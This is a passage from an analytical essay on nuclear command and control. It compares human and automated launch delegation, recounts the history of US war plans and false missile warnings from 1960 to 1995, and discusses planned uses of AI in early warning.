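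Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" chose predelegation or automation but give no number. Neither was among the sixteen actions listed on the response form, which ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack, so the teams came up with these measures themselves. This suggests that the temptation to use them is real, but the study cannot show how common it is. The setting was also artificial. Only 16% of players reported nuclear expertise, the enemy never responded to their moves, and the researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one was likely to be.

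The games also suggest how two cautious governments could start a war. In the second scenario, more than 80% of the teams that could hack the enemy's command network did so, and many players thought this was less escalatory than other options. If the enemy had told its commanders to treat a network failure as a nuclear attack, the hack would have triggered the launch it was meant to prevent. Perimeter's conditions were safer in this respect because they required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as lost communications.

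Automation is also a questionable remedy for hacking, because an automated system needs working sensors and software, and the enemy may already have access to both. A commander with written instructions can act without a network.

### A human delegate and a machine delegate

| | Human commander | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | May die, panic or lose contact with the forces | Does not panic, but may fail in conditions that nobody could test |
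| Refusal | Can refuse a launch, rightly or wrongly | Launches whenever it registers that its conditions are met |
| Unforeseen facts | May notice that the instructions do not fit the situation | Applies its rules or selects the closest scenario |
| Deception | Vulnerable to forged orders and false reports | Vulnerable to false sensor data and altered software |
| Credibility of the threat | An enemy may doubt that a person would launch | Possibly higher, if the enemy believes the system is on |
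| Accountability | Superiors can question, replace or punish the commander | Responsibility falls on the leader who switched it on and the people who designed it |

A single machine could be safer than several commanders who can each launch on their own. Eisenhower gave his instructions to six or seven commanders, any of whom might have acted wrongly. If seven commanders each had an independent 0.01 chance of launching wrongly, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 0.07. A machine with a 0.05 chance would be safer than all seven together, though five times as likely to launch wrongly as any one of them.

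Engineers can run a program through thousands of simulated attacks, which they cannot do with a commander, but these tests cover only attacks somebody has imagined. Suppose one enemy missile destroys the capital by accident, and the enemy's leader immediately explains the mistake over the radio and stands down the rest of the force. A commander who heard the broadcast could wait, but a machine would wait only if its designers had written a rule for such a broadcast.

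The commander's judgement is valuable here because the radio gives the commander information that the machine lacks. An officer sealed in a bunker with only Perimeter's readings would have little more information than the machine. Replacing a well-informed regional commander with software would therefore lose far more judgement than replacing that officer.

Accountability matters mainly before a war, since there may be no courts or governments left afterwards. Eisenhower could question his commanders and replace anyone who seemed reckless. A president could order similar checks on software, but would depend on engineers to explain the results. Machine learning is harder to check and explain because its workings are more opaque than the fixed rules that Schwartz and Horowitz attribute to Perimeter.

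### What a leader gives up by switching the system on

A leader with sole authority to switch on an automated system keeps legal control of its activation. The leader's remaining practical control over the launch depends on when the system takes over.

The Soviet Perimeter system, as Yarynich described it, transferred launch authority only after contact with the leadership had failed. While contact held, the leaders could still decide for themselves. If they were dead, they had no control to lose, but leaders who were alive and cut off would have lost theirs. They might have known that an explosion was an accident and been unable to tell the officers in the bunker.

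In Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, automatic mode would take over while the president was alive and within reach. Suppose the president switches it on during a crisis, and three days later the algorithms mistake a sensor fault for an attack. The software finds the closest scenario and sends the order. The president might have recognised the mistake, but that would matter only if there was time to switch the system off, and a system built to save minutes would leave very little.

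The president influenced Thursday's launch only by choosing on Monday to switch the system on, without knowing about the fault. The engineers who decided which signals count as an attack would have had more practical control over the launch than the president.

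## Did leaders have practical control before AI?

American presidents have always been able to refuse to use nuclear weapons, and none has used them since August 1945. They have had much less influence over what an attack would consist of, because military planners settled that months or years beforehand. The history of American war plans therefore only partly supports a common assumption in warnings about artificial intelligence in nuclear command, that leaders have practical control today and could lose it to software.

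### The first integrated war plan

Until 1960 the Air Force, the Navy and the regional commanders each had their own nuclear plans, which often assigned weapons to the same targets. Eisenhower approved a joint staff to combine these plans. General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, directed the staff at his headquarters in Omaha, and most of its officers came from the Air Force. Its first plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962 (SIOP-62), took effect in April 1961.

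The full plan would have sent more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It listed more than a dozen options, but they differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. Only the bombers and missiles on alert would attack if there was almost no warning, but nearly all the forces would join with fourteen hours' notice. Every option included both military bases and cities, and China was a target even if it had stayed out of the war. John Rubel, a Pentagon official who attended a briefing in December 1960, recalled someone asking Power whether he could leave China out. Power said he could, but hoped nobody would think of it, because it would spoil the plan.

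Eisenhower had sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to examine the work on SIOP-62, the nuclear war plan. Kistiakowsky reported that the planners were assigning far more weapons than the targets required, and Eisenhower told an aide that the findings "frighten the devil out of me". Rejecting the plan would have meant going back to uncoordinated plans. He left office a few weeks later, with SIOP-62 about to take effect.

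Kennedy learned of the problem in stages. According to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs told the White House in the spring of 1961 to expect 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China at first, and 325 million within six months. In July, Bundy warned Kennedy that the plan might leave him "very little choice as to how you face the moment of thermonuclear truth". Lemnitzer gave the formal briefing on 13 September, during the Berlin crisis. He told Kennedy that the planners had designed the attack to be carried out as a whole, and that doing only part of it would involve grave risks.

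Lemnitzer had a technical case. The plan relied on some weapons to destroy air defences before bombers flew over them, and it spaced out explosions so that one would not destroy the next aircraft to arrive. Leaving out strikes on one country could therefore endanger crews on their way to another. But the planners had chosen this design before Kennedy took office.

Kennedy asked whether the plan could soon include alternatives, and by mid-1962 McNamara had obtained a revised version. Its five main options separated Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and cities, so a president could at least hold back the attack on cities. A president with a year's notice and a determined defense secretary could therefore change the options, but in September 1961 Kennedy would have had to use the plan he had inherited.

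### The search for smaller options

Richard Nixon received his briefing on the nuclear war plan a week after his inauguration in January 1969. Even the smallest of the main options would have used well over a thousand weapons. A year later, in a public report to Congress, he asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have no choice except to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that the mass killing of Americans would follow. Kissinger, then his national security adviser, doubted that Soviet leaders would believe a threat to launch such a large attack in a limited conflict. In 1973 Kissinger said that having no option but to kill 80 million people "is the height of immorality".

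The military regarded targeting as its own business and told civilian officials little about it. A Pentagon panel outlined options for smaller strikes in 1972. Schlesinger, who had studied the subject at RAND, became defense secretary in 1973 and pushed for them, and Nixon signed a directive in January 1974. The first war plan to include the new options took effect in January 1976, seven years after Nixon's briefing and more than a year after he resigned.

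Some of the delay came from the way planners built an attack. They started with a list of targets and a required probability of destroying each one. Computer programs then helped them match weapons to targets, choose routes and time the arrivals. The required probability largely determined the size of the attack. Suppose one weapon has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. Two independent weapons have a 0.91 chance, and three have a 0.973 chance. If the required probability is 0.90, an attack on 100 targets needs 200 weapons. If it is 0.95, the same attack needs 300. A president who asked for a limited strike on 100 targets could therefore get an attack with 200 weapons or 300, depending on a figure he had probably never seen.

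Each new option also required new routes, timings and missile data, which planners had to calculate and distribute to the crews. Until the Air Force modernised the Minuteman system in the 1970s, giving a missile a target that was not already in its memory could take most of a day. Under the original Minuteman design, crews could launch the missiles only as a full squadron of fifty. Kennedy's Pentagon had the system changed so that crews could launch fewer at a time.

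Planners and political leaders could also mean different things by "limited". The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Kissinger asked the military for a limited response to a hypothetical Soviet invasion of Iran. The first proposal called for using nearly 200 nuclear weapons on Soviet territory near the border. Kissinger was appalled and, because no invasion was under way, had time to send it back. The next version used so few weapons that he thought it would look feeble.

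### Butler and Blair on the pressure to launch

General George Lee Butler took over the Strategic Air Command in 1991 and, by his own account, went through a list of more than 12,000 targets one at a time. He later called the war plan "the single most absurd and irresponsible document I had ever reviewed", with the possible exception of its Soviet counterpart. He cut most of the targets. He also complained that the launch procedure was built to push a president towards firing before the first warhead landed.

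Blair calls this "jamming" the president. He argues that missiles in silos and fixed command posts might not survive an attack, so a plan that depends on them works only if the president answers quickly. Officers therefore follow checklists that assume a quick answer, and they rehearse them until everyone expects the president to authorise retaliation immediately, even if nobody wants a war.

Butler is a strong witness because he was the general who would have briefed the president. But he made these remarks in a book of interviews published in 1998, after he had retired and publicly called for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The procedures he described may have changed since then. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launching on warning, though Blair says exercises continued to put presidents under the same pressure.

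Chambers and colleagues, whose study for Congress rejected the image of a conveyor belt, would reply that a president can wait, because a country that loses every silo can still retaliate from submarines. Blair's own figures support this, since he estimates that two submarines on patrol in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads.

Blair and his critics therefore agree that the weapons would survive, but disagree about whether anyone would be left to send the order. That is why he would remove the silo missiles, end launch on warning and spend the money on moving the president and successors quickly to command centres that could survive. A president who trusted those arrangements would have less to lose by waiting, and so more practical control.

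Presidents have sometimes waited when officers alerted them to possible threats. Blair says missile activity in Asia prompted several such alerts in the decade before 2018, and none ended in a launch. These alerts are only weak evidence of how a president would respond to a large Russian attack, because a single North Korean missile could not destroy the silos. Blair also warns that Strategic Command now tries to start the procedure earlier, sometimes before a missile has left the ground, which gives the president more time but poorer evidence.

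Pressure can also keep leaders from launching. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, thought a sudden massive attack could cause "erratic behavior and hesitation" in American leaders. A president who froze would not launch, even though he had not decided against it.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation of this decision called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's codes. In a 2020 talk, *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making*, Weiner noted the long-standing argument that vulnerable silo missiles make a launch on warning more likely. The simulation puts people in the situation where such a launch would happen.

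The player, acting as president, hears an alarm and follows an officer to a secure room, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that the country will lose all its intercontinental missiles if the president has not decided when the clock reaches zero. The player receives three recommended attack options. According to Salisbury CND's *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, a reprint of a 2022 article, the least destructive option is expected to cause 5 to 15 million casualties. Someone also advises the player to pass launch authority to the vice president in case the president dies. The simulation stops when the military aide displays the codes, so players never learn whether the attack was real or what their order did.

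Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, one of the project's partners, says that Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, but does not give the number of participants. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) described the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and said the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally during an attack.

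Accounts of the results differ. Kütt said in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprinted newspaper report, that the great majority of participants up to then had chosen one of the three attacks and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, says that two-thirds chose to launch, even when warned that the alarm might be false. If a third declined, that is more than "very few". Kütt may have been describing an early group, or the two accounts may have differed in how they counted people who asked to wait. Neither account gives the number of players who chose each attack. Weiner and Kütt's *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), a dataset with transcripts of what players did and of the interviews afterwards, could resolve the difference. They withheld it until December 2025.

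Even the lower figure suggests that most people in this position would launch, but it is less clear how far this applies to presidents. A player knows that nobody will die, has never met the advisers and has not had years in office to think about the decision. These differences might make a real president more cautious or more frightened.

The scenario also follows Blair's account of the launch procedure, which his critics dispute. The clock measures the time until the silo missiles are lost, and every option offered is an attack. Chambers and colleagues could object that a good briefing would also explain what would survive if the president waited. The project's main supporter is Global Zero, the disarmament movement that Blair co-founded. These points do not invalidate the results as evidence of how people behave under the procedure Blair described, but the results cannot establish that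 the real procedure is the same.

### What happens when the menu changes

Players in the simulation might have launched because of the clock, the warning about the missiles or the choice of three attacks. Weiner used a survey to test the effect of the choices separately. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, some respondents saw only attacks with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, including some who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths. The article gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

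Adding a worse attack to the options may have the opposite effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports surveys of 2,957 American adults by a team that included the psychologist Paul Slovic and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command. Respondents imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and lose between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, depending on the survey, or end it with a nuclear weapon. Half were told the weapon would kill about 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half were told about 2 million. Everyone later chose again, this time among the ground war and both nuclear strikes.

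Scientific American reports that many people who had first rejected a nuclear strike later chose the one that would kill 100,000. Post concludes that listing more options can make nuclear use more likely, because one option makes another look better. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect.

The two halves of the sample need to be interpreted separately. People who refused to kill 2 million people and later accepted killing 100,000 may have had the same preferences all along, since they were not offered the smaller strike at first. Only people who rejected the smaller strike and then accepted it when the larger one was also offered show a decoy effect. Some of them may also have changed their minds because the question was repeated and presented as a revised military plan. The article does not separate these groups.

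If the effect is real, it weakens the agenda-setter model's assumption that adding larger attacks to a menu does not change which one the leader picks. In the 1970s, Nixon and Kissinger wanted smaller attack options so that a president would not have to choose between doing nothing and killing tens of millions of people. Critics feared that these options would make nuclear war easier to start. The effect would support that concern, because an attack expected to kill 100,000 people would look more acceptable on a page that also lists one expected to kill millions.

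### What software would add or remove

If planners already decided what presidents could choose from, software that drafts options would change who or what frames those choices, and perhaps how well. Sometimes it could give a leader more control than Kennedy had. In a slow crisis, a program that prepared a new option in minutes, instead of hours or days, would let a president send a proposal back, as Kissinger did with the Iran plan, until it matched what he wanted. During a missile attack, the same speed would help less because the president would still need time to understand the new option.

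Even before AI, secrecy kept the war plan from most civilian officials for decades. But someone with enough authority could eventually read it, as Butler did, and ask the planners why each target was there. People can inspect a conventional computer program in much the same way if its rules are written down. They may not be able to do this with a machine-learning system, because its ranking of options can depend on millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as reasons.

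Planners' figures could also look more certain than they were. The sociologist Lynn Eden found that for decades American planners calculated blast damage but left out fire damage, which they considered too hard to predict. For large weapons over cities, fire could destroy a much wider area than the blast. Presidents therefore saw precise estimates that omitted one of the main causes of death. Software could model fire and show a range of estimates, or it could repeat the omission faster and with more apparent precision.

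Giving leaders more options would help only if those options included restraint. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" listed on the same page as the attack options and in the same format. Blair says the nuclear football already holds a one-page chart of the major options. If that page doesn't list waiting, planners could add it without software.

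## How were false warnings caught?

Waiting helps a president only if somebody uses the time to find out whether the warning is real. During the Cold War, American officers usually settled that question before anyone called the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report on two false alarms that June, described three levels of conference call:

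- In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what their sensors and screens showed.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections of possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

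There were so many calls because of the always/never problem. A satellite sensitive enough to detect every missile also picks up other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground, and making it less sensitive would risk missing an attack.

### The Moon over Greenland, October 1960

On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule in Greenland picked up an echo from the rising Moon and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's official history of the radar network, says NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system had not predicted where any missile would land. The Moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, far longer than a missile would. The station had started operating only four days earlier and still lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms.

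Popular versions are more dramatic than Ray's. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, describes signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles. Ray gives neither figure. The percentage may describe what the highest alarm level was supposed to mean, not what anyone at NORAD believed. In another popular story, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, where he was unlikely to be during a Soviet attack. Ray does not mention this exchange or any call to the president, and does not say how long the staff took to decide.

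Engineers then stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Soon vehicles driving near the antennas set off false reports, and later satellites and their debris did too.

### A simulated attack on live screens, November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that technicians were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow moved onto the live display. Newspapers had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

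The best account of the response is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared and not from the first alert.

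By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, says that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but he was writing privately within two weeks of the event and admitted several other mistakes, so his account is more credible on this point.

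Carter was not on the call, though he may have come close to hearing about the reported attack. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and three calls are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski was told the number on the screen well before he learned that officers doubted it.

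NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a test centre away from the live system. The centre cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### The failed chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. The command's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. Later, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

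The fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000. NORAD's staff could not see these numbers because they had no display of their outgoing messages.

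Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the mistake within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered routine precautions, so the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

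Three days later, engineers trying to find the fault ran the computers in the same configuration and caused a second false alarm. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) says officers dealt with this alarm without a threat assessment conference. In July, Brown told Carter that the suspect chip had not failed again in tests, so the diagnosis was probable but not certain.

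### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Most of what outsiders know about this case comes from Petrov, who described it to journalists years later. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. Ground radars had detected nothing, though real missiles would at first have been below their horizon. By his account, he decided within about five minutes to tell his superiors that the alarm was false, though he was not sure. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

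Writers often claim that Petrov's decision saved the world. In 2026 the Irregular Warfare Center described a "human margin that kept 1983 from becoming the last year of recorded history". The same year, the political scientist Nathan Orlando argued in the journal *Survival* that if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing, but Petrov said he reported a false alarm.

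Petrov could not launch anything. A report of an attack would have gone to the General Staff, and only the Soviet leadership could have ordered retaliation. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no such decision could rest on a single warning system. Russia has an interest in saying so, but the claim that Petrov "almost certainly" prevented a nuclear war requires evidence that every later check would have failed, and there is none. His judgement still mattered, because it kept a false report from reaching his superiors with an officer's endorsement when they might have believed it. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very tense.

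### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw an object climbing fast, on a path that could have been the start of a submarine missile attack. An attack could plausibly begin with a single missile, since an explosion high above Russia could blind its radars before a larger strike. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

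This alarm is the only one of the five known to have reached a head of state. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers kept tracking the rocket and concluded within minutes that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen.

Yeltsin's remark shows that the system alerted him, but not that he considered a launch, though in some retellings he was moments from ordering retaliation. He may also have wanted to look in command, since he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya.

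### What a second kind of sensor adds

Dual phenomenology checks a warning against two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, that are prone to different errors. Sunlight can trigger a false warning from an infrared satellite but not from a radar, and the reverse is true of a radar echo from the Moon.

Bayes' rule shows how much more a president can trust a warning that both kinds of sensor confirm. It combines the chance of an attack before the alarm, called the prior, with how often the alarm sounds when there is an attack and when there is not. All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose that during a crisis the prior is 1 in 1,000. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000 when there is no attack. If it sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

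(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ [(0.001 × 0.99) + (0.999 × 0.001)] ≈ 0.50

A warning to the president therefore has only about a 50% chance of being correct, even though the sensor is right 99.9% of the time when nothing is happening. In a million such moments, a thousand would be real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give 999 false alarms.

| Illustrative case | Real attacks detected per million moments | False alarms per million moments | Chance that the warning is real |
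|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, one sensor | 990 | 999 | About 50% |
| Crisis, two independent sensors agree | 980 | 1 | About 99.9% |
| Crisis, two sensors agree but share software | 980 | 500 | About 66% |
| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 | 1,000 | About 0.1% |

When a warning requires two independent sensors to agree, a false one gets through only if both give a false alarm at the same moment, which happens one time in a million. Real attacks still trigger both sensors 98% of the time.

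The third row shows a hypothetical case in which both sensors send their data through the same software, which 1 time in 2,000 makes both appear to confirm an attack that is not happening. The sensors are as good as before, but a double confirmation is now wrong about a third of the time. Confirmation from an independent second sensor multiplies the odds of a real attack by 990, while confirmation from one that shares this software only doubles them.

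The last row uses a peacetime prior of 1 in a million. An alarm that meant an even chance of attack in the crisis means a 1 in 1,000 chance here. Alarms from two independent sensors would raise that only to about 50%. An officer who dismisses a single alarm in peacetime is therefore usually right, even without knowing what caused it.

A sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence. If one sensor in the crisis example gives a warning and an independent one detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 50% to about 1%. Officers reasoned roughly this way in 1979 and 1980. This reasoning works only if the second sensor has had time to detect the missiles, and in Blair's timetable the radars need at least ten minutes to detect a missile from Russia.

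Two sensors can also produce a false warning when both correctly detect a launch that is not an attack. The Norwegian rocket really was flying, so an infrared satellite and a radar could both have reported it correctly. Its flight path showed that it was not a threat. Flight paths also resolved a warning in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise and one seemed at first as if it might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, says the call ended after five minutes, when officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

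### When the checks share a source of error

The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose after the sensors had done their work, in the computers and communication lines that everyone relied on.

| Alarm | Where the error arose | What exposed it | Time to recognise it | Highest level it is known to have reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar | No predicted impacts | Not recorded | NORAD |
| November 1979 | NORAD's computers | Data sent directly from satellites and radars | Six to eight minutes | National security adviser, on Gates's account |
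| June 1980 | NORAD's outgoing messages | Direct sensor data, NORAD's own screens and inconsistent numbers | Minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| Petrov, 1983 | Satellites | Too few missiles for a first strike | About five minutes, on Petrov's account | Petrov's superiors |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Interpretation of a real launch | Flight path | Minutes | President |

Officers outside NORAD could catch the 1979 error because the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. The older radars that tracked missiles from the Soviet Union sent their data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. For those missiles, the other posts could check the satellite data themselves but had to rely on NORAD's analysis of the radar data. If a computer fault had produced a false radar track that matched a false satellite signal,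 the two would have seemed to the other posts to confirm each other.

Officers who read the same processed display may all make the same mistake, as may officials who must agree on a launch. A conference of four command posts therefore may not provide four independent opinions. In November 1979, the simulated attack appeared on the screens of several posts at once, so agreement among officers who had looked only at those screens would not have confirmed that the attack was real.

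The 1980 fault was easier to catch because it was erratic. If the chip had reported the same plausible number of missiles to every post, and that number had grown at a plausible rate, the officers would have lost two of their three reasons for doubt. The third, that the sensors were reporting no missiles, would have helped only if someone thought to check. After the incident, NORAD gave its staff a display of their outgoing messages so that they could notice a mismatch too.

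Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the officers who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who plan the response. They found little formal study of the question, but everyone they asked agreed. If one commander did both jobs, an early belief that the attack was real could influence both the warning and the recommended response, and the president might mistake them for two independent judgements.

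### Good judgement or good luck?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm was reassuring overall, because people had overridden a computer's mistake. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data in June 1980, and they denied that the country had come close to nuclear war.

Congress's auditors, the GAO, were more concerned, saying in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In GAO testimony in 1985, an official said American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These could include steps short of a nuclear launch, like bombers starting their engines or taking off. That might alarm Soviet officers watching for signs of an attack, and their response might then seem to confirm the original false warning. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, an unnamed American defence official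 could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose research the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the outcome depended partly on timing. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The Bayesian example supports this view. When the initial chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000, an alarm from one sensor and none from another left it at 1%. If officials had already put the chance at 1 in 10, the same evidence would have left it at about 52%, and equally skilled officers with the same data would have had good reason to keep preparing for war.

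A handful of successes is also weak evidence of how reliable people are. Officers with a 10% chance of failing at each alarm would still get through five alarms without a failure 59% of the time. The record contains only false alarms, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had identified the error in June 1980, and wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

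The documents for 1979 and 1980 show people reasoning well, so luck is not the whole explanation. But they could check working sensors directly, the errors were obvious within minutes, and no crisis made an attack seem likely. Odom, who followed several of these calls from the White House, argued that autumn against firing missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

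### Orlando's case for breaking procedure

Orlando argues that people prevented disaster in these incidents by using common sense when it conflicted with their instructions, and that doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable. An automated system that followed its instructions perfectly would lack this protection. He accepts using artificial intelligence to analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not to decide whether to launch.

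An alarm in October 1979 fits his argument better than most of the famous cases. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes a West Coast radar that reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile. Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have opened a conference that included Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered doing so but held back. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

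In most of the other American cases, officers caught the error by following procedure, which required them to convene a conference and compare their data. Petrov is a better example of independent judgement, but even his job was to assess the satellite reports. Freedom to depart from instructions can also make things worse. An officer may disbelieve a true warning or believe a false one, as the captain of B-59 may have done when he mistook practice charges for the start of a war.

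The response to the June 1980 false alarm suggests a way to keep some of the benefit without relying on disobedience. The duty controller in Nebraska had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of a missile attack, so he was following procedure when he sent them to their aircraft on the basis of false data. The Strategic Air Command then changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the controller had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

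## How can a machine shape a launch decision that a human makes?

Officers recognised the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they could compare a computer's output with data straight from the sensors. Newer software could make that comparison for them and display only the result. A president who ordered a launch because of that result would still have made the decision, but the software would have done most of the assessment of the evidence.

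### What is in use and what is only planned

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considered indirect use of AI "all but certain".

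American commanders have been more open to AI than Shanahan's first statement suggests. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also wanted to bring AI into "the nuclear systems architecture", though always under human authority. Shanahan quotes the same testimony, so he may not count software that supports a decision as part of the formal procedure. Cotton was stating an intention and did not describe a working system.

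American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missiles, and people interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon at present. They told War on the Rocks that the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, but that work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3.

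In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one continuously updated account of threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The software should also predict how threats will behave and issue "confidence-scored alerts", which could go to an analyst for approval, to a person supervising an automatic process, or directly to other machines. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the alerts should work even with degraded data, and that a successful prototype could lead directly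 to a production contract.

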